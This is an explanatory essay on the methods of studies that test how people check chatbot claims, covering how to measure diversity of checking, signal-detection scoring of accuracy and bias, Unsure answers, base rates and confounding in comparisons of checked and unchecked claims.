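Asking many chatbots and taking the most common answer doesn't eliminate errors. In the Colombian study, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, found almost no multiple-choice questions that every model got wrong, but it did find some among open-ended questions, which are closer to what people normally ask.

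These tests may exaggerate the problem for chatbots that search the web, because Manrique and colleagues gave the models no internet access. A second chatbot that finds a reliable page can correct an error that both models would make from memory, although it can also find the same unreliable page as the first.

A second AI tool may also be more useful in Lau and colleagues' task than in daily life. Another AI tool had no particular tendency to repeat the task's false statements, unless the researchers took them from a chatbot. In daily life, a chatbot's false claims come from a model, and similar models may make the same errors. The tick box for other AI tools gave ChatGPT as its example, although the task presented its own chatbot as ChatGPT-4o, so a participant could have consulted the same model again and earned a point for a new method.

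### Other ways to measure diversity

Suppose Ana gets a working link with the Mallory claim. She opens it and reads the column about Everest, then searches the web and finds a blog post that relies on the column. Finally, she asks another chatbot, which cites the blog post. For the claim about the railway, she opens the link and reads Britannica's entry. She checks none of the other ten claims. Her diversity depends on the measure:

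| Measure | Ana's result |
|---|---|
| Kinds of method used in the whole task | 3 |
| Methods per claim, all twelve claims | 0.33 |
| Methods per claim, the two she checked | 2 |
| AI and non-AI methods | 1 AI, 2 non-AI |
| Independent sources per checked claim | 1 |
| Sequence | Mallory: link, search, chatbot. Railway: link |

To calculate methods per claim, a researcher needs a log or a question after each claim. The average over all twelve claims is ambiguous on its own, because someone who opened one link for each of four claims would also get 0.33. Also reporting the share of claims checked would distinguish that person from Ana.

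Counting AI and non-AI sources separately, as Yazan and colleagues did with page visits, shows whether someone relied only on AI tools, which may share errors. The two kinds of source can be hard to tell apart, because search results can include AI summaries and a blog post under a person's name can be written by a chatbot.

The number of independent sources is the best guide to how much evidence a person has, but counting them takes the most work. The researcher has to trace each page back to where its information came from, and count two pages as one source if one relies on the other or both rely on a third. Two people should do this separately and compare their results, because identifying the origin is often a matter of judgement. If a chatbot gives no sources, the researcher should put its answer in a separate category instead of assuming that it is independent.

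This measure would give different results for the film study. Table Explorer, Chart Builder and Auto Check all used the same file of 1,724 films, so an error in the file could have misled someone who used all three. Auto Check and AI Chat also ran on the same model, GPT-4.1. One participant used AI Chat to re-examine Auto Check's verdicts, which counts as using two tools but may have added little evidence. Another compared the two and got different correlations for the same claim, so she at least knew that something was wrong.

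Recording the order in which people use methods can show why they used another one. In the twelve-claim task, a participant who searches after finding a broken link is replacing missing evidence, while one who searches after reading a relevant page is looking for confirmation. Both score 2, but the first might have used only one method if the link had worked.

Nguyen-Truong and colleagues found that nine participants tended to start with AI and confirm the result by hand, six tended to do the reverse, and four used both at once. Participants also changed their habits during the session. After Auto Check produced a wrong verdict, one participant gave up on it and started relying on charts.

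People also returned to tools they had already used on the same claim, which a count of methods would miss. The researchers logged 289 moves from one tool to the next across 131 claims, or 420 steps including the starting tool for each claim. Across all 156 claims, there were only 331 combinations of a claim and a tool, so at least 89 of the steps were returns.

Sequences of methods are hard to average, but a researcher can summarise them by asking a few questions about each claim. Did the person start with AI? Did they try something else when a link failed? When two sources disagreed, did they look for a third or pick one of the two?

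## Scoring accuracy

Lau and colleagues measured accuracy as percent correct. Participants earned a point for marking a true statement Correct or a false one Incorrect, and the researchers divided the points by twelve. Unsure and wrong answers both earned nothing.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each get eight of the twelve right:

| Person | Six true claims | Six false claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
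| Ana | 5 Correct, 1 Incorrect | 3 Correct, 3 Incorrect | 8 of 12 |
| Ben | 3 Correct, 3 Incorrect | 1 Correct, 5 Incorrect | 8 of 12 |
| Carla | 4 Correct, 2 Unsure | 4 Incorrect, 2 Unsure | 8 of 12 |

Ana, Ben and Carla all score 67%. Ana tends to believe what she reads, and she ends up believing three false claims. Ben tends to doubt, so he believes only one false claim but rejects three true ones. Carla is cautious and chooses Unsure when she doesn't know, and she makes no mistakes.

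This way of scoring favours people who guess. Someone who knows nothing about a claim scores half a point on average by flipping a coin, but none by choosing Unsure. If Carla had guessed on her four Unsure claims, she could have expected a score of ten. She had no way of knowing that Unsure would count as wrong, because this wasn't in the instructions.

### Separating ability from leaning

Signal detection theory replaces percent correct with two scores. Discrimination, or d′ ("d prime"), measures how well a person tells true claims from false ones. Response bias, or c, measures the person's general tendency to call claims true or to call them false.

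According to signal detection theory, each claim gives a reader an impression of how true it is. True claims seem truer on average, but impressions vary, so some false claims seem truer than some true ones. The reader accepts every claim whose impression is above a threshold. d′ is the distance between the average impressions of true and false claims, measured in standard deviations. c is the distance from the midpoint between those averages to the threshold.

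Researchers can't observe impressions, so they estimate both scores from two shares. *H* is the share of true claims a person calls true, and *F* is the share of false claims the person calls true:

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. It is 0 for a share of 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. It is infinite for a share of 0% or 100%, which is a problem in a short task, where many people will accept all six true claims. The usual solution is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. *Can lies be detected unconsciously?*, a study of how well people spot liars, uses this correction.

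For Ana, who called five true claims and three false ones true:

- *H* = 5.5/7 = 0.786, so z(*H*) = 0.79
- *F* = 3.5/7 = 0.5, so z(*F*) = 0
- d′ = 0.79 − 0 = 0.79
- c = −½ (0.79 + 0) = −0.40

For Ben, who called three true claims and one false one true:

- *H* = 3.5/7 = 0.5, so z(*H*) = 0
- *F* = 1.5/7 = 0.214, so z(*F*) = −0.79
- d′ = 0 + 0.79 = 0.79
- c = −½ (0 − 0.79) = +0.40

Ana and Ben separate true from false equally well but lean in opposite directions. A negative c means a leaning towards "true" and a positive c a leaning towards "false". *Misinformation effects in an online sample*, an experiment on memory for false details, uses the same convention. Some lie-detection researchers define *H* as the share of lies that people call lies, which reverses the sign of c, so comparing studies requires checking how each one defines *H*.

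A warning that chatbots make mistakes would probably lead both Ana and Ben to accept fewer claims. Ana might reject more false claims, but Ben, who already doubts too much, might reject more true ones. Their average percent correct could stay the same even though the warning had changed what they both believed.

#### How much d′ adds

When half the claims are false and nobody chooses Unsure, d′ ranks people in nearly the same order as percent correct. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results* reanalysed 14 lie-detection experiments, with 2,349 people and 32,776 judgements, and found that the two measures were almost perfectly correlated. Estimates of bias depended much more on the method of analysis. The main benefit of the calculation in such a task is therefore c, the measure of bias, which percent correct doesn't provide.

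Studies of misinformation show why researchers want both scores. Gehle, Schemer and colleagues (2026), in *News Consumption and Misinformation Recognition*, asked people in several countries to judge whether pro-Russian and anti-Russian statements were true. Using social media for news was unrelated to how well people told true statements from false ones, but it was associated with more balanced judgements. People who got their news through messaging apps were worse at telling true from false and more biased.

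A single value of c may not be enough to describe someone's answers about politics. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a general leaning towards "true" or "false" from myside bias, a tendency to accept claims that fit one's own views. Myside bias probably matters little for claims about honey and sharks. For claims about an election, a researcher would need to calculate c separately for those that suit a participant's side and those that don't.

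The theory also fits some kinds of checking badly. If Carla looks up six claims and guesses the other six, her discrimination is excellent for the claims she looked up and zero for the rest. A single d′ would fall somewhere in between, which doesn't describe how she judged any of the claims.

### Six claims of each kind are too few

One answer can change a person's d′ a great deal. If Ana had accepted all six true claims instead of five, her d′ would have been 1.47, nearly twice as high. The standard error of her d′ is about 0.8, so plausible values run from about −0.7 to 2.3, and she might be excellent at telling true claims from false ones or no better than chance. Her c has a standard error of about 0.4, so her tendency to believe claims could also be due to chance.

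Halving these errors would require four times as many claims. At a minute each, 48 claims would take most of an hour, and participants might tire and stop checking.

Adding 0.5 and 1 also affects d′ when there are few claims. Without this correction, Ana's d′ would be 0.97 instead of 0.79. The correction sets a maximum score, which depends on the number of claims. Someone who gets everything right has a d′ of 2.93 with six claims of each kind, but 4.80 with sixty, so d′ values from tasks of different lengths are not directly comparable.

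Averages for a group are much more precise, because most of the chance errors cancel out across 191 people. But the correction still biases the average, since it tends to pull everyone's d′ towards zero. A hierarchical model, which analyses everyone's answers together, is a better approach. It estimates how much people differ, and moves extreme individual scores towards the group average when there is little evidence behind them. It can also allow for some claims being harder than others.

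*A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to reanalyse 33 experiments, with 37,025 people, that tested games and videos designed to prepare people for manipulative content. Both consistently improved discrimination. The same kind of model would suit the twelve-claim task. It could estimate the average d′ well, but twelve answers are too few to give Ana a precise score.

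### What to do with Unsure answers

Signal detection theory in its basic form has two answers, so a researcher has to decide what Unsure means before calculating d′. The decision makes an enormous difference to Carla's scores:

| Treatment of Carla's four Unsure answers | Percent correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 67% | 0.73 |
| Give half a point for each | 83% | 1.58 |
| Count them as not accepting the claim | 83% | 1.83 |
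| Leave them out | 100% | 2.56 |

Counting Unsure as wrong gives Carla a slightly lower d′ than Ana and Ben, although they each made four mistakes and she made none. This is because it treats her two Unsure answers on false claims as believing the claims.

Percent correct has the same problem, since it depends partly on how willing people are to commit to an answer. Someone with a d′ of 1 and no bias toward answering true or false will get about 69% right if she never chooses Unsure. If she chooses Unsure whenever her impression is within half a standard deviation of the midpoint, she will do so for about a third of the claims and get only 50% of all claims right. Her ability to tell true from false is the same in both cases. Some of the differences in accuracy between Lau and colleagues' participants could therefore come from differences in confidence.

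Leaving out Unsure answers creates the opposite problem, because someone who answers one easy claim correctly and chooses Unsure for the other eleven scores 100%. Counting Unsure as not accepting a claim is reasonable if the aim is to measure how many falsehoods people end up believing, but it still gives Carla credit for two false claims she didn't recognise as false.

The choice of how to count unsure answers affects chatbots' scores too. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, asked ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, to judge 40 political headlines. It called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called three true and four false, and was unsure about 13. Its score is 53% if unsure answers count as wrong and 84% if they are excluded. It rejected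 most of the false headlines but confirmed few of the true ones, a difference that neither score captures.

#### Treating Unsure as a middle rating

A researcher could also code Incorrect, Unsure and Correct as 0, 1 and 2, and subtract the average for false claims from the average for true ones. However, Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, show that this kind of score also depends on how people use the scale. They modelled people who rated headlines from 1 to 7 and were all equally good at telling true from false. The difference in average ratings was 1.00 for people who used the whole scale and 2.18 for people who mostly chose 1 or 7. A training course that only encouraged people to choose extreme ratings would therefore appear to have made them better at spotting misinformation.

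Higham and colleagues recommend the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC area, which uses the order of the ratings but not their size. It is the chance that a person rated a randomly chosen true claim higher than a randomly chosen false one, with a tie counting as half. An area of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means the person rated every true claim above every false one. Of the 36 possible pairs in Carla's answers, she rated the true claim higher in 32 and the same in 4, so her area is 34/36, or 0.94. Ana and Ben each have an area of 0.67.

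In Higham and colleagues' examples, the area varied by only 0.019 between different ways of using the scale. The area is less stable with three possible answers than with seven. For the person with a d′ of 1, the area is about 0.69 if she never chooses Unsure and 0.73 if she chooses Unsure for a third of the claims. That change is still much smaller than the fall in percent correct from 69% to 50%.

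The ROC area depends on Unsure meaning something between Correct and Incorrect. But some participants may choose Unsure because the evidence is inconclusive, as with the Library of Alexandria, and others because they want to finish sooner. Researchers could avoid this ambiguity by making participants choose Correct or Incorrect and then asking how confident they are. If they keep the Unsure button, they should report how often participants used it for true and for false claims.

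### The share of false claims

Percent correct also depends on how many of the claims are false. Someone who accepts every claim scores 50% when half are false, as in Lau and colleagues' task, but 95% when one in twenty is false. In both cases, that person shows no ability to tell true claims from false ones. *Deceptively simple* explains, in a discussion of lie detection, that a tendency to answer "true" affects percent correct when the numbers of true and false messages are unequal.

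In general, if *q* is the share of false claims,

percent correct = (1 − *q*) × share of true claims accepted + *q* × share of false claims rejected.

If people kept accepting and rejecting each kind of claim at the same rate, their scores would be:

| Person | Half of claims false | One in twenty false |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 50% | 95% |
| Ana | 67% | 82% |
| Ben | 67% | 52% |
| Judges 90% of each kind correctly | 90% | 90% |

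Ana and Ben had the same score in the task, but Ana would do much better when most claims are true. Even the person who judges 90% of each kind correctly would then score lower than someone who accepts everything. If the only aim is to maximise percent correct, the best value of c under the theory is ln(*q*/(1 − *q*))/d′. For a d′ of 0.79 and one false claim in twenty, this is about −3.7, which means accepting practically everything.

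Believing everything a chatbot says can still be unwise, because some mistakes do more harm than others. If five of 100 claims are false, someone who accepts everything believes all five. Ana would believe two or three of them but also reject about 16 true claims. Her doubts are worthwhile if believing a falsehood is more than about six times as bad as rejecting a truth. That could easily be true of a claim about the dose of a medicine, but is unlikely for one about the age of sharks. In daily life, someone who doubts a true claim may also just spend a minute looking it up.

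Readers therefore can't treat a score from a task where half the claims are false as the share of a chatbot's claims that someone judges correctly in everyday use. A researcher who reports accuracy separately for true and false claims at least lets readers recalculate overall accuracy for other shares of false claims. For election questions, for example, a reader could set *q* to the 6% in ISD's audit.

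The result would still be a rough guess, because people who are less suspicious outside the task will accept more claims, both true and false. A similar concern applies to decades of lie-detection research. Studies in that field so often use equal numbers of lies and truths that *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examined the evidence partly to consider the implications of this practice.

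### Three more scores from the same answers

Lau and colleagues also calculated three indices by scoring the six claims with usable evidence separately from the six without it:

| Index | Calculation | Other explanations for a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence extraction | Share right of the six claims with a relevant page | Remembering the answer or guessing, without opening the link |
| Misread rate | Share Unsure of the same six claims | Never opening the link, or reading a page that doesn't settle the claim |
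| Evidence-gap resolution | Share right of the six claims without usable evidence | Remembering the answer or guessing |

Each of these indices is based on six claims, so one claim changes it by 16.7 percentage points. If someone would get two-thirds of such claims right in the long run, their score on six has a standard error of about 19 points. A difference of one or two claims between two people is therefore weak evidence that one is more accurate than the other.

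Percent correct is exactly the average of evidence extraction and evidence-gap resolution, because each index covers six claims. The indices can show which set of claims someone's right answers came from, but they aren't independent support for a finding about overall accuracy.

#### Do the indices measure what their names suggest?

"Misread rate" is the most misleading of the three names. An Unsure answer may come from someone who never opened the link and so couldn't have misread the page. The index also leaves out people who misread the page but don't answer Unsure. For example, if Ben takes the Everest column's remark about Mallory's 1924 climb as support for the 1922 claim and marks the claim Correct, he has misread the evidence, but his answer doesn't raise his misread rate. "Unsure rate with a relevant link" would be a more accurate name.

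Evidence extraction has a similar weakness, because participants can score points without reading the evidence. A participant who already knows that Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web gets the point whether or not she opens CERN's page. Someone who accepts all twelve claims without opening any pages scores 50%, because three of the six claims with relevant pages are true.

Lau and colleagues favour the explanation that people resolved evidence gaps by looking for evidence beyond the chatbot, but they also write in their supplementary table that people might "draw on well-calibrated knowledge". The index can't distinguish between the two. If Ben remembers that Hillary and Tenzing climbed Everest first, and Carla searches the web for it, both get a point. The other methods participants reported offer a partial test. People who said they hadn't used a search engine, another AI tool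 or a friend presumably relied on memory or guesswork for these six claims. If they scored as well as everyone else, searching would be a poor explanation for high scores.

A log of clicks and page visits would be better still, because researchers could then calculate accuracy among people who opened the relevant page, and count Unsure answers only when someone saw the evidence.

The difference between evidence extraction and evidence-gap resolution may be more useful than either index alone. Because relevant pages were assigned to claims at random, memory should raise both indices by about the same amount across the whole sample, so the average difference would estimate how much a relevant page helped. The difference is too noisy to use for one person, since it compares six claims with six others.

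### Scoring right and wrong chatbot answers separately

Yazan and colleagues analysed the questions the chatbot got right separately from those it got wrong. For each question, they recorded accuracy (whether the participant chose the right option) and agreement (whether the participant chose the chatbot's option). These were the same when the chatbot was right, but when it was wrong, a participant could reject its answer and still choose another wrong option.

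The results for trust show why it helps to analyze cases where the chatbot was right separately from those where it was wrong. When the chatbot was right, each additional standard deviation of trust in chatbots was associated with about 72% higher odds of a person answering correctly (a coefficient of 0.54). When the chatbot was wrong, it was associated with about 31% lower odds (−0.37). In the combined analysis, the coefficient was only 0.06 and not statistically distinguishable from zero, so a researcher who looked only at overall accuracy would have wrongly concluded that trust made no difference.

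Differences between participants also disappeared in the combined model. Their accuracy varied noticeably when the chatbot was right, and also when it was wrong, but the estimated variation between people across both cases was zero. Participants may have differed mainly in how readily they accepted an answer. People who accepted most answers would then have done well when the chatbot was right and badly when it was wrong, making everyone's overall accuracy about the same.

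Yazan and colleagues measured both participants' agreement with a chatbot and the accuracy of their answers. They randomly gave some participants a chatbot that used emojis and friendly phrases, and others a neutral one. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high for the friendly version. Accuracy on those questions was not detectably different, presumably in part because some people who rejected the neutral chatbot's answer then chose another wrong option.

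DeVerna and colleagues found a similar pattern when they showed people ChatGPT's verdicts on the 40 headlines. Their overall measure was discernment, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones. When there are equal numbers of true and false headlines and people can only answer yes or no, discernment is percent correct on a different scale, so Ana and Ben would both score 33 points. Seeing the verdicts had no detectable effect on average discernment. But belief in the true headlines that ChatGPT had called false fell by 12.75 points, and belief in the false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points.

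When every claim in a true-false task comes from the chatbot, rejecting a true claim is underreliance and accepting a false one is overreliance. The shares of true claims accepted and false claims rejected measure both directly, so they are the better choice for a researcher who wants to know what harm a chatbot's errors do. They contain the same information as d′ and c but are easier to understand. Most readers will know what it means that Ana believed half of the false claims, but few will know how to interpret a c of −0.40. However, d′ is more useful for comparing the ability of people who tend to accept claims with that of people who tend to reject them, provided there are enough claims.

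Separate scores for true and false claims are most informative when the questions the chatbot gets wrong are chosen at random, as in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, because a difference between the scores then can't come from the questions. In Lau and colleagues' task, the questions could explain a difference. If people accepted 80% of the true claims but rejected only 60% of the false ones, they might tend to believe claims, or they might know more about the subjects of the true claims, such as the Eiffel Tower, than about those of the false ones, such as Evelyn Reed.

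Scoring right and wrong answers separately means that each score is based on fewer answers. In Yazan and colleagues' study, each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones, so one question changes a person's score by 33 percentage points. The researchers therefore fitted their models to all 597 answers of each kind instead of scoring individuals.

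## Testing whether checking improves accuracy

Suppose Carla opens the link, reads about Everest and rejects the claim that Mallory reached the summit in 1922. The link may have led her to the right answer, or she might have rejected the claim anyway. Nobody can observe what she would have done without the link. Researchers can compare people who check a lot with people who check little, or the claims a person checked with the ones she didn't. But people who check more may already know more, and the claims they check may be harder. Researchers can avoid these problems by deciding at random who sees which evidence.

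### What the questionnaire predicts

Lau and colleagues compared people, using scores on their questionnaire to predict each outcome in a separate regression. Each slope below is the predicted change in the outcome for one extra point on the questionnaire. An asterisk marks slopes not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Outcome | Slope, whole scale | R² | Slope, verification part | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
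| Reported frequency of checking (0 to 4) | 0.28 | .02 | 0.32 | .04 |
| Number of methods (0 to 4) | 0.15 | .03 | 0.18 | .07 |
| Accuracy on all twelve claims (%) | 6.91 | .06 | 6.56 | .08 |
| Evidence extraction: accuracy on the six claims with a relevant page (%) | 3.51* | .01 | 4.69 | .03 |
| Misread rate: Unsure answers on the same six claims (%) | −3.48* | .02 | −2.35* | .01 |
| Evidence-gap resolution: accuracy on the six claims without usable evidence (%) | 10.32 | .08 | 8.43 | .08 |

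A one-point higher attitude score is associated with a small gain in accuracy, about 0.8 of a claim. One point is a large difference in attitude, because someone would have to move one step up the scale on all 13 statements to score that much higher.

The result for frequency is the weakest of those without an asterisk. If questionnaire scores had nothing to do with frequency, a slope this far from zero would turn up about 4% of the time. Lau and colleagues ran 32 regressions of this kind, so one or two such results would be unsurprising even if none of the variables tested were related. The results for accuracy and evidence-gap resolution are much less likely to be flukes.

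The verification part predicts accuracy slightly better than the whole scale does, with a correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.25. Its slope is smaller because people's scores vary more on the verification statements, so a one-point difference is less unusual.

#### Where the extra right answers came from

Accuracy is the average of evidence extraction and evidence-gap resolution, so its slope is the average of theirs, (3.51 + 10.32) / 2 = 6.91. About three-quarters of high scorers' advantage therefore came from the claims without usable evidence.

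The two slopes differ by 6.8 points, with a standard error of about 2.8 calculated from the published standard errors, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference. Because the software assigned links at random, this also shows that the benefit of a relevant page was about 7 points larger for someone who scored one point lower on the questionnaire. For the verification part, the difference is 3.7 points, with a standard error of 2.4, and could be due to chance.

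When a relevant page was available, each extra point on the whole scale went with 3.5 percentage points more right answers and 3.5 fewer Unsure ones. The share of wrong answers hardly changed, so high scorers committed to an answer more often but made about as many mistakes. For the verification part of the scale, each extra point went with 4.7 percentage points more right answers and only 2.4 fewer Unsure ones, so the share of wrong answers fell by about 2.3 percentage points. All these estimates are imprecise.

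#### Did high scorers search elsewhere?

Lau and colleagues conclude that high scorers "sought corroboration beyond the AI chatbot when evidence was absent". This is plausible, and people with higher scores did use more methods, but the researchers didn't record which claims anyone searched for. They also say that high scorers chose Unsure less often on claims without evidence, although their regressions cover Unsure answers only for claims with a relevant page.

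The questionnaire results on motivation to understand AI are a reason to doubt their explanation. The slope for this motivation was 6.63 for evidence-gap resolution, which is very unlikely to be due to chance, but only 0.03 (standard error 0.04) for the number of methods. People who were more curious about how AI works did better on the claims without evidence but used hardly any more methods. They may have known more, or been better at spotting an implausible claim.

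This isn't decisive, because the count of methods doesn't measure how often someone used each one. The slope for frequency was 0.18 with a standard error of 0.10, so motivated people may have checked somewhat more often using the same methods.

### The missing correlation

Lau and colleagues write that people who "actually engaged in more verification behaviour" were better at telling true claims from false ones, but their regressions don't test this. Every regression predicts from a questionnaire score, and none relates accuracy to how often people checked or how many methods they used.

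It is tempting to fill the gap by reasoning that high scorers check more and high scorers are more accurate, so people who check more must be more accurate. With correlations as weak as these, that doesn't follow. The whole scale has a correlation of 0.15 with frequency and 0.25 with accuracy. Suppose all three quantities are measured in standard deviations. Then each outcome has a part that the questionnaire predicts and a remainder that it doesn't:

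frequency = 0.15 × score + remainder

accuracy = 0.25 × score + remainder

The remainders have standard deviations of √(1 − 0.15²) = 0.989 and √(1 − 0.25²) = 0.968. If *ρ* is the correlation between them, the correlation between frequency and accuracy is

*r* = 0.15 × 0.25 + 0.989 × 0.968 × *ρ* ≈ 0.04 + 0.96*ρ*.

The regressions give no information about *ρ*, which can be anything from −1 to 1. The missing correlation could therefore lie anywhere from about −0.92 to 0.99. At the bottom of this range, the people who reported the most checking would have been the least accurate. The range is about as wide for the number of methods.

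The published results are compatible with a strong positive relation between checking and accuracy, with none, and with a negative one, though a value near either end of the range is unlikely. The relation could be negative because people who know the answers have little reason to check. Lau and colleagues offer their data on request, and anyone who has them could quickly calculate the correlation.

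#### Could checking explain the whole result?

Suppose high scorers were more accurate only because they checked more often. The correlation between the questionnaire and accuracy would then be the product of two others:

0.25 = 0.15 × (correlation between frequency and accuracy).

The last correlation would have to be about 1.7, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1. The same calculation with the number of methods gives 1.4. Taken at face value, the figures mean reported checking can't be the only reason high scorers did better.

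Real checking could still be the explanation if people reported it inaccurately. If they reported checking about as accurately as people report their media use, the correlation between reports and behaviour would be 0.38. The questionnaire's correlation with real checking would then be about 0.15 / 0.38, or 0.39, and real checking would need a correlation of about 0.64 with accuracy. That is possible, but very strong for a task with only twelve claims. The correlation of 0.15 is also uncertain, so these calculations are only a rough guide.

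The questionnaire came first, so accuracy can't have caused the questionnaire scores, but something else could have caused both. A well-read, attentive person might agree that checking sources is important and also already know that the Stanford Prison Experiment took place in 1971. The researchers didn't measure prior knowledge, so they can't distinguish that person from someone who looked up the date.

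### Comparing people and comparing questions

Yazan and colleagues did relate checking to accuracy. They used logged page visits and messages to predict whether each of 1,194 answers was right, controlling for whether the chatbot was right, how hard each question was, and participants' self-reported trust and familiarity. The table shows the change in the log odds of a right answer for each standard deviation increase in a behaviour. An asterisk marks coefficients that are unlikely to be due to chance.

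| Behaviour | All answers | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to AI pages | 0.20* | 0.53* | 0.11 |
| Visits to other pages | −0.03 | −0.14 | 0.08 |
| Messages to the study's chatbot | 0.20* | 0.17 | 0.22 |

A coefficient of 0.20 means about 22% higher odds of answering correctly. Whether the chatbot was right mattered far more than what people did to check its answer. The odds of answering correctly were almost eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong.

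Among page visits, only those to AI pages predicted accuracy. The researchers suspect that many people looked for a single page that agreed with the chatbot and then stopped. The questions may also explain this result, because ordinary sources often disagree on the answers.

#### Is it the page or the person?

The coefficient of 0.20 mixes between-person and within-person associations. Suppose Ana visits an average of three AI pages per question and Ben visits none. A between-person comparison tests whether Ana gets more questions right than Ben. A within-person comparison tests whether Ana does better on questions where she visits five AI pages than on those where she visits one.

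Yazan and colleagues separated them by giving each participant an average for the whole task and, for each question, a deviation from that average:

| Behaviour | Between people | Within a person |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to AI pages | 0.29* | 0.00 |
| Visits to other pages | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Messages to the study's chatbot | 0.13 | 0.15* |

People who visited more AI pages were more accurate overall, but they were no more accurate on questions where they visited more of these pages than they usually did.

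The within-person comparison is the better guide to whether visiting a page helps, because Ana's education, intelligence and general knowledge stay the same from one question to the next. Ana and Ben differ in these traits, and the statistical model can't fully adjust for the differences, partly because the researchers left education out of it. People who consult several AI tools might be better educated, more persistent, or better at asking questions.

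#### Should people consult a second AI tool?

Yazan and colleagues advise people to consult other AI tools, which can search many websites at once, and say that "merely consulting other sources combats reliance". If visiting other AI tools helped, participants should have done better on the questions where they visited more AI pages than usual. The estimated effect is 0.00 with a standard error of 0.07, so plausible values run from 13% lower odds of a right answer to 15% higher. There is therefore no sign that the visits helped, although a small benefit is possible.

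The advice also has little support for cases where the chatbot is wrong, which is when people need it most. In those cases, visits to AI pages had no detectable relation to accuracy (coefficient 0.11). The relation was clear only when the chatbot was right (0.53), so another AI tool may mostly have reassured people about correct answers. AI tools also share errors, which is another reason to expect them to help less with wrong answers. However, the difference between the two coefficients could be due to chance.

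The advice goes further than the evidence, though it may still be right. The analysis counts pages, and perhaps only the first AI page helps, which would weaken the within-person relation. People may also turn to another AI tool mainly when they find a question hard, which would hide a real benefit.

The only behaviour with a detectable within-person relation with accuracy was sending messages to the study's own chatbot, which isn't a check by the definition used here. The result may also depend on the design, because the researchers planted the wrong first answers and a live chatbot, which could correct them, replied to follow-up questions. A chatbot might be less likely to correct a mistake of its own.

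#### Knowing more without checking more

Participants also rated how well they understood seven AI-related terms, such as "hallucination", which is when a chatbot makes up false information. When the chatbot was wrong, each additional standard deviation of this self-rated literacy was associated with about 51% higher odds of a correct answer. But literacy didn't predict whether people visited any pages or sent any messages.

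Lau and colleagues found a similar result for motivation, though the two studies differ in almost every detail. In their study, people who wanted to understand AI were more accurate but didn't use more checking methods. People who understand AI may get more out of each check, or they may need fewer checks. Yazan and colleagues favor the explanation that AI-literate users judge what they find more critically.

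When the chatbot was wrong, people who said they knew more about the topic were less likely to answer correctly. Their odds of a correct answer were about 36% lower for each standard deviation increase in self-reported familiarity.

### How choosing hard claims hides the benefit

Even if checking always helps, checked claims can have lower scores than unchecked ones. Suppose a group of people judge 240 claims, half of them easy and half hard. They check few of the easy claims and most of the hard ones:

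| Claims | Right without checking | Right after checking |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 of 100 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Hard | 8 of 20 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| All | 98 of 120 (82%) | 79 of 120 (66%) |

Checking raises accuracy by 5 percentage points on easy claims and by 20 points on hard ones. In the bottom row, which combines easy and hard claims, accuracy is 16 points lower with checking, because 100 of the 120 checked claims are hard while 100 of the 120 unchecked claims are easy. This kind of reversal is known as Simpson's paradox.

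Comparing checked and unchecked claims separately for easy and hard claims solves the problem in this example. There are 120 easy claims and 120 hard ones, so the fair estimate is the average of 5 and 20 points, or 12.5 points in favour of checking.

With real data, the difficulty of a claim depends on who is reading it. The Everest claim is easy for Ben, who remembers Hillary and Tenzing, and hard for Carla. If Carla checks it and Ben doesn't, adjusting for the claim's average difficulty won't make the comparison fair. Yazan and colleagues adjusted for each question's average difficulty, how familiar participants felt with it and how hard they thought it was for the chatbot, but they couldn't adjust for everything that made a particular person hesitate. Their within-person estimate of 0.00 could therefore reflect a real benefit cancelled out by a tendency to consult AI on harder questions.

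The opposite bias can make checking look more useful than it is. Someone who knows a lot about railways may look up when the Stockton and Darlington Railway opened because that's easy for her, but skip a claim about copyright treaties because she doesn't know where to start. She would then be checking the claims she'd have got right anyway. Without knowing which bias is stronger, a researcher can't say whether the raw difference is too high or too low.

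### Experiments that change the evidence

Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding what evidence people see instead of waiting for them to look for it.

Huang and Hong (2025), in *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, tested this with 15 people aged 22 to 27 from a technical university. They turned 30 true-false statements about Alzheimer's disease into questions and put them to ChatGPT, then running the now outdated GPT-3.5, which answered 28 correctly. Participants first judged the answers from what they already knew, then judged them again with ten Google results beside each one.

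| Result | Answers alone | With Google results |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 28 | 19.6 (70%) | 21.7 (77%) |
| Wrong answers not accepted, out of 2 | 1.0 (50%) | 0.5 (27%) |
| All answers judged correctly | 69% | 74% |
| Average time per answer | 39 seconds | 82 seconds |

Overall accuracy rose, but only because nearly all the answers were right. Participants accepted more answers, both right and wrong. If half of the answers had been wrong and participants had behaved the same way, their accuracy would have fallen from about 60% to 52%.

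The fall in the second row is less alarming than it looks, because Huang and Hong counted "I'm not sure" as not accepting an answer. At first, only three people rejected ChatGPT's claim that people have occasionally recovered from Alzheimer's disease, and nobody rejected its claim that tremor is a common symptom. Most of the other apparent successes must have been "not sure" answers. With the Google results, three people rejected the claim about tremor, but others went from unsure to believing a wrong answer. The results mentioned tremor in connection with Parkinson's disease without saying that it isn't typical of Alzheimer's.

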